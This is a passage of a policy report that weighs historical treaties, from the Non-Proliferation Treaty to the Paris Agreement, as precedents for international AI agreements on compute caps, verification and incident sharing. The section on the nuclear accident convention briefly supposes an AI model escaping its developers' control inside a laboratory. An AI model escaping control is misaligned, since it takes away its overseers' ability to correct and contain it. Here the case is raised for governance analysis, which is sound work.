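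A week later the Soviet co-chairman, Alexei Roshchin, offered a compromise that let states make inspection agreements with the IAEA individually or together. This allowed Euratom to negotiate as a group, although the text did not name it. The two powers and the American allies then argued for months, largely over one sentence. The United States put three versions to its allies. Only one won general support, and the Soviet Union accepted it in January 1968.

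Some State Department officials wanted to settle for voluntary inspections to protect relations with West Germany and Italy. If Washington had taken this advice, the reluctant allies would have set the level of the treaty. The allies did influence how the inspections would work, but every member without nuclear weapons still had to accept inspections.

Other states responded to the August drafts with what ACDA calls an "avalanche of amendments".

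| Demand | Some of its supporters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger wording on peaceful nuclear energy | Mexico | Accepted in revised form |
| Right to create regions free of nuclear weapons | Mexico | Accepted |
| Duty of the nuclear powers to disarm | Brazil, India, Romania | Only a general duty to negotiate in good faith |
| A time limit on the treaty | Italy, West Germany, Japan | A conference after 25 years to decide whether to continue |
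| Automatic reviews every five years | West Germany, Romania, Spain | Reviews every five years if a majority asks |
| Inspections in the nuclear powers too | Canada, India, Sweden | Refused, but the US and Britain volunteered to accept some |
| Right to develop nuclear explosives for peaceful uses | Brazil, India | Refused, but the nuclear powers would provide explosions as a service |
| Promise not to use nuclear weapons against states without them | Many non-aligned states | Refused |

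The two powers accepted changes that required little of them and refused nearly everything that would have restricted their own weapons. When they submitted the drafts, President Johnson defended this imbalance in *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty* (1967). He argued that the issue was now whether nations would stop a bad situation from becoming worse, rather than whether some states had nuclear weapons and others did not.

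The co-chairmen also found a way round the committee's consensus rule. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* records Roshchin's observation that the committee could not endorse the treaty without unanimity, but that the co-chairmen could still report it to the UN General Assembly. They did so in March 1968. In May they counted only 60 to 80 supporters among 124 states, so they agreed on what ACDA calls "cosmetic changes", including revised articles on peaceful uses and peaceful explosions. These won over most of Latin America. On 12 June the Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

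Outvoted states could still refuse to join, as Gilligan points out about treaties in general. India and France announced they would not sign, and India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. West Germany mattered most to Moscow. Roshchin told Foster that West Germany had to join before the nuclear powers completed their ratification, and the Soviet Union agreed to ratify only in November 1969, four days before West Germany signed.

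The final treaty required more than the August drafts, mainly because it added inspections. It probably could not have been reached without the deal between the two powers, since it needed both of them and their quarrel over NATO had blocked the text. But other states were also pressing them. The General Assembly had passed a resolution on the subject in 1965, and states without nuclear weapons were planning their own conference. The two powers hurried to finish before those states could use the conference to make demands on them.

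### The Biological Weapons Convention

The American and Soviet co-chairmen used the same method for biological weapons. Britain had proposed a treaty on these weapons alone, and the United States supported this. The Soviet Union and many non-aligned countries wanted to deal with chemical weapons at the same time. According to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, the Soviet Union warned that a separate treaty might intensify the chemical arms race.

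On 30 March 1971, Moscow suddenly changed its position on the Biological Weapons Convention. Just over four months later, the United States submitted one draft, and the Soviet Union and six of its allies submitted another. The two drafts were identical except for the title (Office of the Historian, *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-2, Documents on Arms Control, 1969-1972*). The General Assembly commended the convention that December by 110 votes to none (Federation of American Scientists). It came into force in March 1975, after 22 governments had ratified it (ICRC, *The Biological Weapons Convention*).

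The wider group's clearest influence came before the two powers agreed. Britain suggested a separate treaty on biological weapons, and the treaty probably includes a duty to keep negotiating about chemical weapons because some countries wanted to ban those too. The day after the two powers submitted their drafts, Senator Edmund Muskie (1971), in *Ban on Biological Weapons*, pointed to this duty and hoped that the treaty would be a first step towards eliminating chemical weapons.

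The final convention kept the most important features of the bilateral draft. It banned biological weapons completely and provided no inspections. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) report in *Governing dual-use technologies*, a study of past security agreements and their lessons for AI, that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. The convention was more even-handed on paper than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it banned the same weapons for everyone, but the Soviet Union ignored it despite having helped draft it. A reluctant state has little need to weaken a text if nobody will check whether it complies.

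Members later tried to add inspections. Rissanen (2002), in *Left in Limbo*, describes how their 2001 review conference broke off in a dispute over the group negotiating a verification protocol, after the United States made a new proposal late on the last afternoon. Wasil and colleagues write that the United States rejected a proposed verification method because it might reveal commercial secrets. This is a fairly clear case of weak early terms becoming the fallback. Still, if the two powers had insisted on inspections in 1971, there might have been no convention.

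The joint drafting probably mattered less than the Soviet change of mind. Once both powers wanted a separate treaty, they wrote one in only four months. The United States also gave up little by signing, because it had already renounced biological weapons on its own.

Wasil and colleagues conclude that an international AI agreement will probably need effective verification because AI may have great strategic value. Without it, a ban on large training runs would be open to the same abuse.

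### The Chemical Weapons Convention

A treaty on chemical weapons took another two decades. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003), negotiations at the United Nations lasted 25 years before the convention opened for signature in January 1993. Near the end of these talks, the United States and the Soviet Union made two agreements with each other.

They signed the first in Wyoming in September 1989. It was an experiment in which each side would share data on its chemical weapons and let the other inspect some of its sites. According to FAS, in the first phase, in 1990, the two governments exchanged general data and visited each other's sites. In the second, in 1994, they exchanged more detailed data and each carried out five inspections.

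The second agreement followed in June 1990. According to FAS's *CWC Timeline*, both sides promised to stop making chemical weapons, to start destroying them by the end of 1992 and to have no more than 5,000 tons of chemical agent left by 2002. Inspectors would watch the destruction on site. In the agreement, which FAS reproduces, the two sides say they wish to begin "without waiting" for the multilateral convention to come into force.

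The Arms Control Association's *The Final Push for U.S. Chemical Weapons Demilitarization* puts the Soviet stockpile at about 40,000 metric tons and the American one at 63 million pounds, or nearly 29,000 metric tons. The 1990 agreement would therefore have let the Soviet Union keep about an eighth of its stock and the United States about a sixth.

The wider convention went much further. Every member must destroy all its chemical weapons and the factories that made them. Inspectors from an international organisation also visit commercial chemical plants, and a member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection, which the accused state may not refuse. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency reports that by January 2003, 144 countries had joined and the inspectors had carried out more than 1,050 inspections, but no member had demanded a challenge inspection.

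The 1990 agreement fared badly by comparison. By January 2003, nearly six years after the wider convention came into force, the two parties had still not completed the agreement's verification protocol. Russia, which inherited the Soviet weapons, also struggled to pay for destroying them and fell behind.

The agreement was also shallower than it looked. The US Congress had passed a law in 1986 requiring the destruction of most kinds of American chemical weapons by 1994. According to FAS, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, announced in January 1989 that his country had stopped making chemical weapons and would start destroying them once it had a plant to do so. Each government was therefore promising something it had largely decided to do anyway. The inspections were new, but they depended on the protocol that the two sides never finished.

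The two deals were certainly meant to help produce the convention. FAS's *U.S.-Russian Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding on Chemical Weapons* (1996), a government fact sheet, gives the aim as helping with negotiation, ratification and implementation. But the ten inspections of 1994 took place after the convention had opened for signature, so they can't have influenced its text. They could only help the two governments prepare to carry it out. Also, in January 1989, eight months before the Wyoming memorandum, an international conference in Paris had already called for an early convention.

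The end of the Cold War made both the bilateral deals and the wider convention easier to reach. The deals may still have reassured other governments that the two states with enormous stockpiles would accept destruction and inspection. That contribution would be modest, and it did not depend on the bilateral agreement working. American and Chinese testing institutes could similarly try out an inspection method whose main value would be its lessons for a later, wider agreement, but they would need to do so before negotiators finished the wider text.

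### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

During the Cold War, American and Soviet warships and aircraft often came dangerously close to one another. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the two governments accepted rules to prevent collisions and provocative manoeuvres. No other country joined it, but others copied it. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists eleven more NATO countries that signed their own agreements with Moscow, including Britain, France, West Germany and Turkey.

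The first agreement spread to more states without a wider negotiation. This was practical because the Soviet Union was a party to every deal, and the NATO navies did not need such deals with one another. Twelve short texts were therefore enough, whereas deals between every pair of the thirteen states would have required 78. The copies are good evidence that the first agreement was influential, although each of these governments also had its own reasons to avoid a collision with a Soviet ship.

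The United States and China agreed in 1998 to consult each other about safety at sea. NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, notes that dangerous incidents continued, including a collision between an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter in 2001. A multilateral code came only in April 2014, in the Pacific, when naval leaders from 21 countries met in China and adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which covers safe manoeuvres and communication. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that the code met strong resistance at first, particularly from China.

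The code included many more countries than any of the bilateral agreements, but it has less legal force. According to the U.S. Pacific Fleet, it passed by an overwhelming majority and is not legally binding. China probably found a voluntary code easier to accept. If so, this is a mild example of the ceiling effect, because a code for the western Pacific would be nearly pointless without the Chinese navy.

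The American-Soviet agreement did not lead directly to this code. The code came 42 years later and concerns different rivals, and the Naval Institute traces its technical rules to the international collision regulations of 1972, which many states negotiated. At most, the older agreement showed that rival navies could follow common rules.

In the Pacific, a bilateral deal also followed the wider one. In November 2014, seven months after the code, the American and Chinese navies announced a memorandum on safe behaviour when their ships and aircraft meet. A general code can therefore provide a text for the two states that most need it. The 1998 agreement is a reason not to expect too much from the planned US-Chinese channel for AI incidents, because two governments may have a regular way to discuss accidents and still do little to prevent them.

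### The Basel Accord

A bank's capital is the money, mainly from its shareholders, that can absorb losses before depositors lose money. Regulators require a minimum, but capital is expensive, so banks in strict countries complain that foreign competitors can lend more cheaply, as American banks did in the 1980s. This gave regulators who wanted banks to hold more capital a reason to want other countries to require it too.

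After three months of talks in Washington and London, American and British regulators published a joint proposal on 8 January 1987. The Bank of England's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987) defines "primary capital" and sorts a bank's assets by risk into five classes, weighted at 0, 10, 25, 50 and 100 per cent. Suppose a bank lends 100 to companies, weighted at 100 per cent, and 100 to other banks for less than a year, weighted at 25 per cent. Its weighted assets are 125, so a minimum of 8 per cent would require capital of 10.

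The proposal did not specify the minimum. The regulators only promised to set and publish one, and they expected most banks to hold more. They also disagreed about some of the weights. Britain gave loans to local authorities a weight of 25 per cent, while the United States generally chose 50. Two of the three American agencies objected in a footnote to one of the weights for government debt.

The regulators wanted other countries to adopt the proposal. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) expresses the hope that others, "notably Japan", will follow. The American announcement, by the Comptroller of the Currency, FDIC and Federal Reserve Board (1987), presents the proposal as a step towards international minimum standards.

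A committee of central banks and regulators from the main financial countries was already working on bank capital rules in Basel. It published its own proposal in December 1987, eleven months after the American-British one, and concluded the Basel Accord in July 1988. The accord set a minimum capital ratio of 8 per cent, a figure the American-British proposal had lacked. GlobalCapital's *The Basel Proposals* describes this minimum as one of the accord's main innovations.

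It also accepted weaker kinds of capital. Banks could meet up to half the minimum from a second tier, which included part of the unrealised gains on shares they owned. This suited Japanese banks, which owned many shares. The January proposal had kept such gains out of primary capital, although supervisors meant to take some account of them separately. It is hard to say whether the final level was higher or lower, because the definition of capital became looser but the bilateral text set no minimum to compare with the final 8 per cent.

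People disagree about why the other countries went along. On one view, the United States and Britain coerced them. A foreign bank that wanted to do business in New York or London needed approval from American or British regulators, who could obstruct banks with too little capital. This would be an example of what Gruber calls go-it-alone power. The two countries planned to introduce their system soon after public consultation ended in April 1987, without waiting for other countries, and they singled out Japan.

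On the other view, the countries shared an interest in safer banks and fair competition. According to the Bank of England's notice, the initiative was a response to demands from international banks, and the proposal drew on two years of work by the Basel Committee. The Committee's *Proposals for international convergence of capital measurement and capital standards* (1987) describes several years of efforts to strengthen banks and remove a source of unfair competition. But regulators rarely admit to threats in a consultation paper, so these documents are weak evidence against coercion.

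The two views are compatible. Countries can share an interest in having a common standard and still disagree about which one, and a government that controls a large market has an advantage in that dispute. The concession to Japanese banks suggests that the countries also bargained, since Japan would not have needed a concession to agree if it had no power to resist.

The joint proposal probably made the accord come sooner. The committee had been working on the subject for years, and it had a full proposal less than a year after two of its most important members agreed. The accord might still have happened without the joint proposal. Wide acceptance also does not prove that a standard is good. Thomas Oatley, a political scientist, argues that the consequences of the accord suggest such regulation "may be more harmful than helpful".

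For AI, the Basel case is the most encouraging precedent for starting with allies, but its lesson is narrow because the United States and Britain had markets that other countries' banks wanted to enter. Two smaller allies with an equally good AI test would have much less influence.

### Rivals and allies

The allies in the Basel case worked faster than the rivals negotiating on nuclear weapons, who took nearly a year to get from their breakthrough to an incomplete draft. But the same rivals wrote a draft on biological weapons in about four months. Speed therefore seems to depend more on how much the two governments want the same thing than on whether they are allies.

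Allies may find it easier than rivals to state their disagreements openly. The American and British regulators published their different weights side by side, whereas the two superpowers agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly by saying nothing about NATO. Leaving a disagreement unstated can work for a prohibition, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size, but it would be much less useful for joint evaluation, which depends on shared methods.

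Rivals also have to persuade their own allies. The hardest bargaining over nuclear inspections was between the United States and its European partners, and the Soviet Union failed to win over Romania. A US-Chinese compute agreement might meet similar resistance in the Netherlands and Japan, which make machines needed to produce advanced chips and would have to help enforce any limit on them.

Bringing more countries into the talks did not clearly weaken the strict parts of the two-party text in any of the three arms treaties. This is some evidence against the fear that a larger group will dilute what two powers have already agreed. But the American and Soviet co-chairmen controlled the drafts and could reject amendments. Two ordinary members of the committee could not have protected their text in this way just by agreeing first.

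These cases may also be unusual, because the two powers succeeded in each of them. ACDA concludes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was the only negotiable part of President Johnson's seven-point arms control programme of 1966. That treaty mainly restrained other countries. The biological and chemical agreements covered weapons that at least one of the two powers had already decided to give up, and the naval rules protected both sides' crews.

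A cap on the largest AI training runs would require each rival to limit something it hopes will give it a decisive advantage. The closest parallel in these years is probably the American attempt to limit long-range missiles and defences against them. The United States proposed a freeze in Geneva, but the Soviet Union was not interested. In March 1967 the Americans offered to start separate talks in Moscow the next month, but the Soviet Union did not reply. President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, raised the subject again in June with the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who was not ready to discuss it. In September McNamara announced that the United States would build a limited missile defence of its own.

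## Histories in which many states negotiated from the start

The United States and the Soviet Union controlled the drafts of the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, so they could protect their text. No pair of states had that control in the four negotiations below, and dozens of governments could object. One of the resulting treaties is still not in force after thirty years because a few named states have not ratified it. The members of another decided to abolish chemicals that they had agreed only to halve three years earlier.

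### The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that a 1963 treaty had not banned. Governments began negotiating it in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus. The most detailed account is *Unfinished Business*, a history published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

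By June 1996 the hardest question was which states had to ratify the test ban treaty before it could take effect. China, Russia and Britain wanted to require ratification by the five recognised nuclear powers and also by India, Israel and Pakistan, which had nuclear programmes but had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They considered these three states pivotal because they saw the test ban mainly as a way to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The British ambassador, Michael Weston, argued that if the treaty needed only a certain number of ratifications, nobody could be sure that any of the states that mattered would join.

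Other governments suggested easier rules. The table compares some of them with the ratifications the treaty has today.

| Ratifications needed | Proposed by | Enough today? |
|---|---|---|
| Any 30 | Japan | Yes |
| Any 60 | Australia and Indonesia | Yes |
| Any 65 | India, in August 1996 | Yes |
| 40, including the five recognised nuclear powers | Sweden | No |
| Any 75 after five years, but if a member calls a conference, two-thirds must vote to go ahead | The chairman, Jaap Ramaker | Probably |
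| All of 44 named states | Adopted | No |

The long list of names is therefore not the only obstacle. Sweden's modest proposal would also have failed, because the United States and China have never ratified. But states might have behaved differently under another rule. UNIDIR notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention could take effect once any 65 states ratified it. This helped President Clinton persuade the Senate in 1997, because the treaty was about to take effect without the United States, and Americans would have lost influence over how it worked.

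India objected to the test ban because it would let the nuclear powers keep the weapons they had already developed. In January 1996 it demanded that the treaty take effect only after all parties had promised to eliminate nuclear weapons within ten years. The nuclear powers would never have accepted this. In June India announced that it would not sign the treaty or accept a text that required its signature for the treaty to take effect. On 8 August it proposed that the treaty take effect once any 65 states had ratified it, and warned that it would block the text if entry into force still depended on India.

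India may therefore have been willing to stay outside and let the others go ahead. It vetoed the text at least partly because the others refused to go ahead without it. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, instead accused India of making impossible demands as a pretext for destroying the treaty. We can't tell who was right, because nobody tested India's offer.

Ramaker had tried to solve the problem with the staged rule in the table, but he presented it only about a week before his deadline for ending the talks. China, Russia, Pakistan and Britain rejected it. Clinton then persuaded the British prime minister, John Major, to be more flexible, but the new instructions reached Weston too late. Ramaker settled on a list of the 44 conference members that had nuclear reactors. This avoided singling out India, Israel and Pakistan, but it gave each of the 44 the power to stop the treaty.

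A reluctant government can weaken an agreement by insisting that too many states join, as well as by pushing for weak commitments. UNIDIR reports that one senior European diplomat called the test ban treaty's entry-into-force rule "Britain's Revenge", and that the British foreign secretary, Malcolm Rifkind, had opposed a test ban when he was defence minister. This doesn't prove that Britain meant to stop the treaty from taking effect. But requiring every important state to take part, though it sounds responsible, has the same effect as a veto if one of them is sure to refuse.

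China weakened the treaty by insisting that any inspection of a suspected test site require at least 30 votes on the treaty's executive council. The United States agreed because China might otherwise not have signed, even though Washington had been telling everyone that the text was final. India was furious, because its own proposals had not been adopted.

### How the veto moved

India blocked the treaty in August 1996, then blocked the committee's report on the talks, so the conference had nothing to send to the UN General Assembly. Belgium got round this by asking the conference to issue the text as an official document, a routine request that nobody objected to in time. Australia attached that document to a resolution in the General Assembly, which can adopt a text by majority vote. The resolution had 127 co-sponsors, more than two-thirds of the UN's members, which ended any plans to amend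 the treaty. On 10 September the Assembly adopted the resolution by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions.

The manoeuvre required a finished text that nearly everyone supported and a second body with a different voting rule. It also helped that the Assembly had unanimously asked for the treaty in 1993, as Hall (2026) recalls in *30 years later*. Several states that voted for the treaty still complained that Australia had undermined the consensus rule.

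But the Assembly adopted the list of 44 with the rest of the text, so India could still block the treaty's entry into force, though it could no longer block the text itself. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said that with this article the treaty would "never enter into force". Malaysia, which supported the treaty, made much the same complaint, according to the UN's *Press Release GA/9081* (1996).

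So far Ghose has been right. CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026) reports that 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it by July 2026. The treaty still lacked nine of the 44 ratifications it requires. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, while China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

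The American case shows that a legislature can block an agreement its government has accepted. Clinton was the first to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. ADST (2016), an American association that records diplomats' memories, describes this as the first security treaty the Senate had turned down since the Treaty of Versailles. Clinton promised to continue the American moratorium on tests anyway. Russia later gave the missing American ratification as its reason for withdrawing its own. When several states each hold a veto, none has to take the blame for the result, and persuading only one achieves little.

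The treaty has still had some effect. Its members have built 307 of the 337 planned monitoring stations and laboratories, which detect the tremors and radioactive traces of a test. Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's organisation, explained in Chernenko's interview for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, that members cannot inspect a suspicious site until the treaty is in force. States have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. India, Pakistan and North Korea, which never signed the treaty, carried out all the confirmed tests since 1996.

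The treaty does not explain all of this decline. The United States and Russia had stopped testing before the negotiations began, and China announced its moratorium as they were ending. By the definition of depth that Downs and colleagues use, the treaty required little from the states that had already finished their tests and a great deal from India.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. The members raised their targets for cutting CFCs twice in five years.

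| Decision | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 80% of the 1986 level from 1993, then 50% from 1998 | The same cuts, up to ten years later |
| London, 1990 | None by 2000 | None by 2010 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% of the 1986 level from 1994, none from 1996 | None by 2010 |

There were exceptions for essential uses. Developing countries later accepted intermediate steps, which the UN Environment Programme's *Annex A* lists as a freeze in 1999 and cuts of 50 per cent by 2005 and 85 per cent by 2007. The London meeting also added other chemicals, including carbon tetrachloride.

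The level could rise partly because the members did not need to negotiate a new treaty each time. They can speed up cuts in a chemical they already control by adopting an "adjustment" to the protocol. They must first try to reach consensus, but the wording published by METI, Japan's trade ministry, allows a two-thirds vote as a last resort. The adjustment then binds every member, normally six months after the UN has notified them, according to the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. A state that loses the vote can't opt out by declining to ratify, as it could with an ordinary amendment.

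The voting rule protected groups of states but not individual states. In 1987, the majority also had to account for at least half of the members' consumption, which favoured the large industrial countries. In London, the members replaced this requirement with separate majorities among the developed and the developing countries, so each group could block a proposal if most of its members opposed it.

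The members have adopted their adjustments by consensus and seem never to have needed such a vote, so the protocol does not appear to be a case of a majority overruling a reluctant minority. The rule may still have mattered, because a state has less reason to hold out when the others can outvote it, but this is hard to prove.

*Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018) reproduces a less famous provision, under which the original cut to 50 per cent would happen automatically unless two-thirds of the members, accounting for two-thirds of the consumption, voted against it. This reversed the advantage that Underdal thought opponents of new measures usually have, because opponents of the cut needed a two-thirds majority to stop it.

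The protocol also penalized countries that stayed outside it. Under UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)*, members had to ban CFC imports from non-members starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. They would later ban products containing the chemicals as well. If a member refused to accept controls on a newly added chemical, the others would treat it as a non-member for trade in that chemical. Outsiders that could prove they were making the same cuts were exempt. This worked because the members included the main producers. If most of the supply had come from outsiders, a trade ban would have harmed the members more.

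Developing countries got easier terms and money. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person could delay its cuts for ten years. Within that limit, a country of a billion people could use up to 300,000 tonnes a year, roughly a quarter of world use in the mid-1980s. China and India were therefore becoming pivotal, even though they used few CFCs at the time. Neither joined in 1987, but China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after developed countries agreed at the London meeting to set up a fund that would pay the extra cost of replacing the chemicals.

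The bargain protected both sides. The poorer members had to make the cuts, but the London text acknowledged that their ability to do so would depend on the promised money and technology. If these did not arrive, a country could notify the other members that it was unable to comply, and the usual procedure for violations would be suspended while the members decided what to do. This made the promise of help more credible, because the recipients could stop cooperating if the donors broke it.

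UNEP's *Success in the making* (2012) reports that by 2011 the members of the Montreal Protocol had together cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals by about 98 per cent, and developing countries had cut theirs by more than 87 per cent.

The rules were only part of the reason the limits tightened, because many governments also came to want stricter ones. Soon after the 1987 meeting, scientists established that CFCs were causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In March 1988 DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making them, and substitutes turned out to be cheaper than many companies had feared. When the least willing party comes to want stricter limits, a stricter agreement becomes possible under any voting rule. The adjustment procedure let members act quickly on the new evidence, and the trade ban and the fund brought in states that had not changed their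 minds.

A compute threshold would suit the adjustment procedure well, because it is a single number that governments would need to revise often. But each state would have to agree in advance to obey a later decision it might oppose. Governments may accept this more readily for refrigerants than for a technology they think their security depends on.

### The nuclear accident convention

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. That summer, experts meeting at the IAEA took about four weeks to draft the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Governments adopted it on 26 September, five months after the explosion. It came into force in October because it needed the consent of only three states.

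Under the convention, a state must immediately report a serious accident to the IAEA and any country that may be affected. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and provide further information as it becomes available. This duty covers reactors "wherever located", fuel plants, waste stores and the transport of nuclear materials.

The convention requires a state to report an accident only if radioactive material has crossed a border, or may do so, and could matter for safety in another country. It sets no radiation threshold, so the state where the accident happened first judges whether it must report. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five recognised nuclear powers promised to report these voluntarily. There are no inspectors or penalties, and members may opt out of binding arbitration.

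With another year, the experts might have agreed on a numerical threshold, and governments did introduce a common scale for the severity of nuclear accidents in 1990. But the nuclear powers would probably have insisted on excluding weapons however long the talks lasted. The text was ready so soon partly because the experts could start from voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had published on the same subject in 1985.

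In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, but no government reported an accident. Scientists concluded that it had most probably come from the southern Urals, where Russia has a plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied that the plant was responsible. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to harm anyone's health. Without a figure defining which releases must be reported, a government could argue that it had no duty to report this one even if it was the source.

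AI incident sharing could easily begin in the same way, with a duty that covers only serious harm to another country and excludes military systems. Such an agreement would be worth having, and governments could probably conclude it quickly after a frightening accident. But radiation sets off detectors in other countries, which gives a government a reason to report a nuclear accident before someone else does. If an AI model escapes its developers' control inside a laboratory and they stop it, outsiders may never find out.

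### Copenhagen and Paris

In December 2009 governments met in Copenhagen to agree on what should follow the Kyoto Protocol. On the last day, President Obama agreed on a short text, the Copenhagen Accord, with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. About two dozen other governments accepted it. Then it went to the full conference, which works by consensus. Venezuela, Bolivia, Sudan, Tuvalu and a few others objected, so the conference only "took note" of the accord instead of adopting it.

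The least willing states had already limited the content of the Copenhagen Accord in private, so it left every country to choose its own target. Other states then blocked its formal adoption. Some of them, such as Tuvalu, a low-lying island state, wanted much more, while others were angry that a few leaders had written the text without them. Consensus therefore let states on both sides of the argument damage the agreement, leaving a weak text with no formal standing.

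Six years later in Paris, nearly 200 parties adopted a treaty. Every five years, each party must submit a national target more ambitious than its last, and it must report on its progress. The treaty doesn't oblige parties to meet their targets.

A popular explanation of the difference is that the United States and China agreed first. On 12 November 2014, thirteen months before the Paris conference ended, Obama and President Xi Jinping announced their targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025. By around 2030, China would stop its carbon dioxide emissions from rising and get about a fifth of its energy from non-fossil sources.

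There is good evidence that the joint announcement influenced the wider talks. American opponents of climate treaties had long argued that China would do nothing, and many developing countries had argued that the rich should act alone, so the announcement weakened both positions. It also supplied some of the wording of the Paris Agreement. Rich and poor countries had argued for two decades over the principle that their responsibilities differ, and the announcement repeated that principle but added "in light of different national circumstances". A UN conference in Lima used the phrase a month later, and the Paris Agreement then included it.

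But important parts of the agreement were in place before the announcement. In 2011 the parties decided to negotiate an agreement that would apply to all of them, and in 2013 they invited every country to submit a target of its own choosing. The European Union agreed on its target for 2030 in October 2014, a few weeks before the meeting in Beijing. The United States and China would probably have had to publish targets in 2015 anyway, so we don't know how much further each went because of the other. Unlike the identical drafts for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, their announcement did not provide draft text for the wider treaty, and it settled nothing about money for poor countries.

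Self-chosen targets can't explain the difference by themselves either, because the Copenhagen Accord had them too. They were probably necessary, since neither China nor the United States would have accepted a number set by others. But the timing had changed by 2015. More than 180 countries submitted their targets before or during the Paris conference, so each government knew roughly what the others would do before it accepted the treaty, whereas at Copenhagen many had to decide overnight.

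The third explanation is diplomacy. In Copenhagen, national leaders arrived at the end and tried to write the text themselves. The French invited them for the first day and then sent them home, consulted widely and kept control of a single draft. Copenhagen differed in much the same way from the next conference, in Cancún in 2010. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* (Kalfagianni and Young, 2022), a review of 147 articles, reports that researchers widely blame the Danish government's weak leadership for the failure in 2009. These researchers attribute the Mexican government's success in Cancún to its control of the agenda, its openness and a negotiating text that was ready in time.

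Cancún is the most useful test of these explanations. The conference adopted most of the Copenhagen Accord's contents a year later, without any new agreement between the United States and China. Bolivia objected, but the Mexican chair, Patricia Espinosa, ruled that consensus did not give one state a veto. A skilful chair can therefore be enough to get a modest text past a few objectors. Skilful chairing is less likely to have persuaded China to accept a treaty that applied to rich and poor countries alike.

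The Beijing announcement probably made success in Paris more likely, and it may have raised other countries' expectations of one another. It does not show that two powers must agree first. An agreement between the same two powers was also central to the failure in Copenhagen, where it came at the last moment and left the other countries no time to respond.

### The Senate and the word "should"

American law limited what the Paris Agreement could require. The US Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority, and in 1997 it voted 95 to 0 against any climate agreement that set binding limits for rich countries but not for developing ones. Obama had no prospect of winning 67 votes, and his government could join without them only if the agreement's new duties were mostly procedural, like those in the climate convention the Senate had approved in 1992.

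The negotiators therefore required parties to set targets but not to meet them. The parties "shall" prepare targets, submit them and take measures aimed at achieving them. On the last day, American lawyers noticed that the final draft also said that developed countries "shall" set targets for absolute cuts across their whole economies. The lawyers insisted on "should". An official read out the change in a list of technical corrections, and the conference adopted the treaty.

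The ceiling effect was strong for how binding the targets could be. Because the United States was pivotal, about a third of its senators in effect set that limit for every country. But they did not decide how large the targets were, since the European Union could still promise more than the United States.

The drawback was that the Paris Agreement depended on each government's continued goodwill. US presidents could join or leave it without the Senate, and President Trump took the United States out twice, with the second withdrawal taking effect in January 2026. The first round of targets also fell well short of what the agreement's temperature goal required. In *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?*, Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025) doubt that the goal itself will make up for this. They looked for ambitious but non-binding goals in nearly 700 environmental agreements and found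 that such goals might have changed policy on only two problems, acid rain in Europe and damage to the ozone layer. Even there, the goals mainly encouraged governments that were already keen to act.

### What each device required

| Device | Where states used it | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a blocked text to a body that votes | Test ban | A finished text with overwhelming support |
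| Low threshold for entry into force | Nuclear accident convention | An agreement that is useful even without some important states |
| Binding adjustments by majority | Ozone | States' consent in advance, and a number to adjust |
| Trade restrictions on outsiders | Ozone | Members that control most of the supply |
| Money and extra time | Ozone | Richer members who gain more than they pay |
| Self-chosen targets | Climate | Willingness to accept a low total at first |
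| Leaving out the most sensitive matters | Nuclear accident convention | Useful cooperation on what remains |

Only the measures in the ozone agreement clearly made reluctant states do more. The General Assembly vote got the test ban's text adopted but couldn't make India sign, and self-chosen targets let willing states do more but required little of the others. Such targets would also be of little use for a compute cap in a weakest-link problem, where the result depends on the state that does the least.

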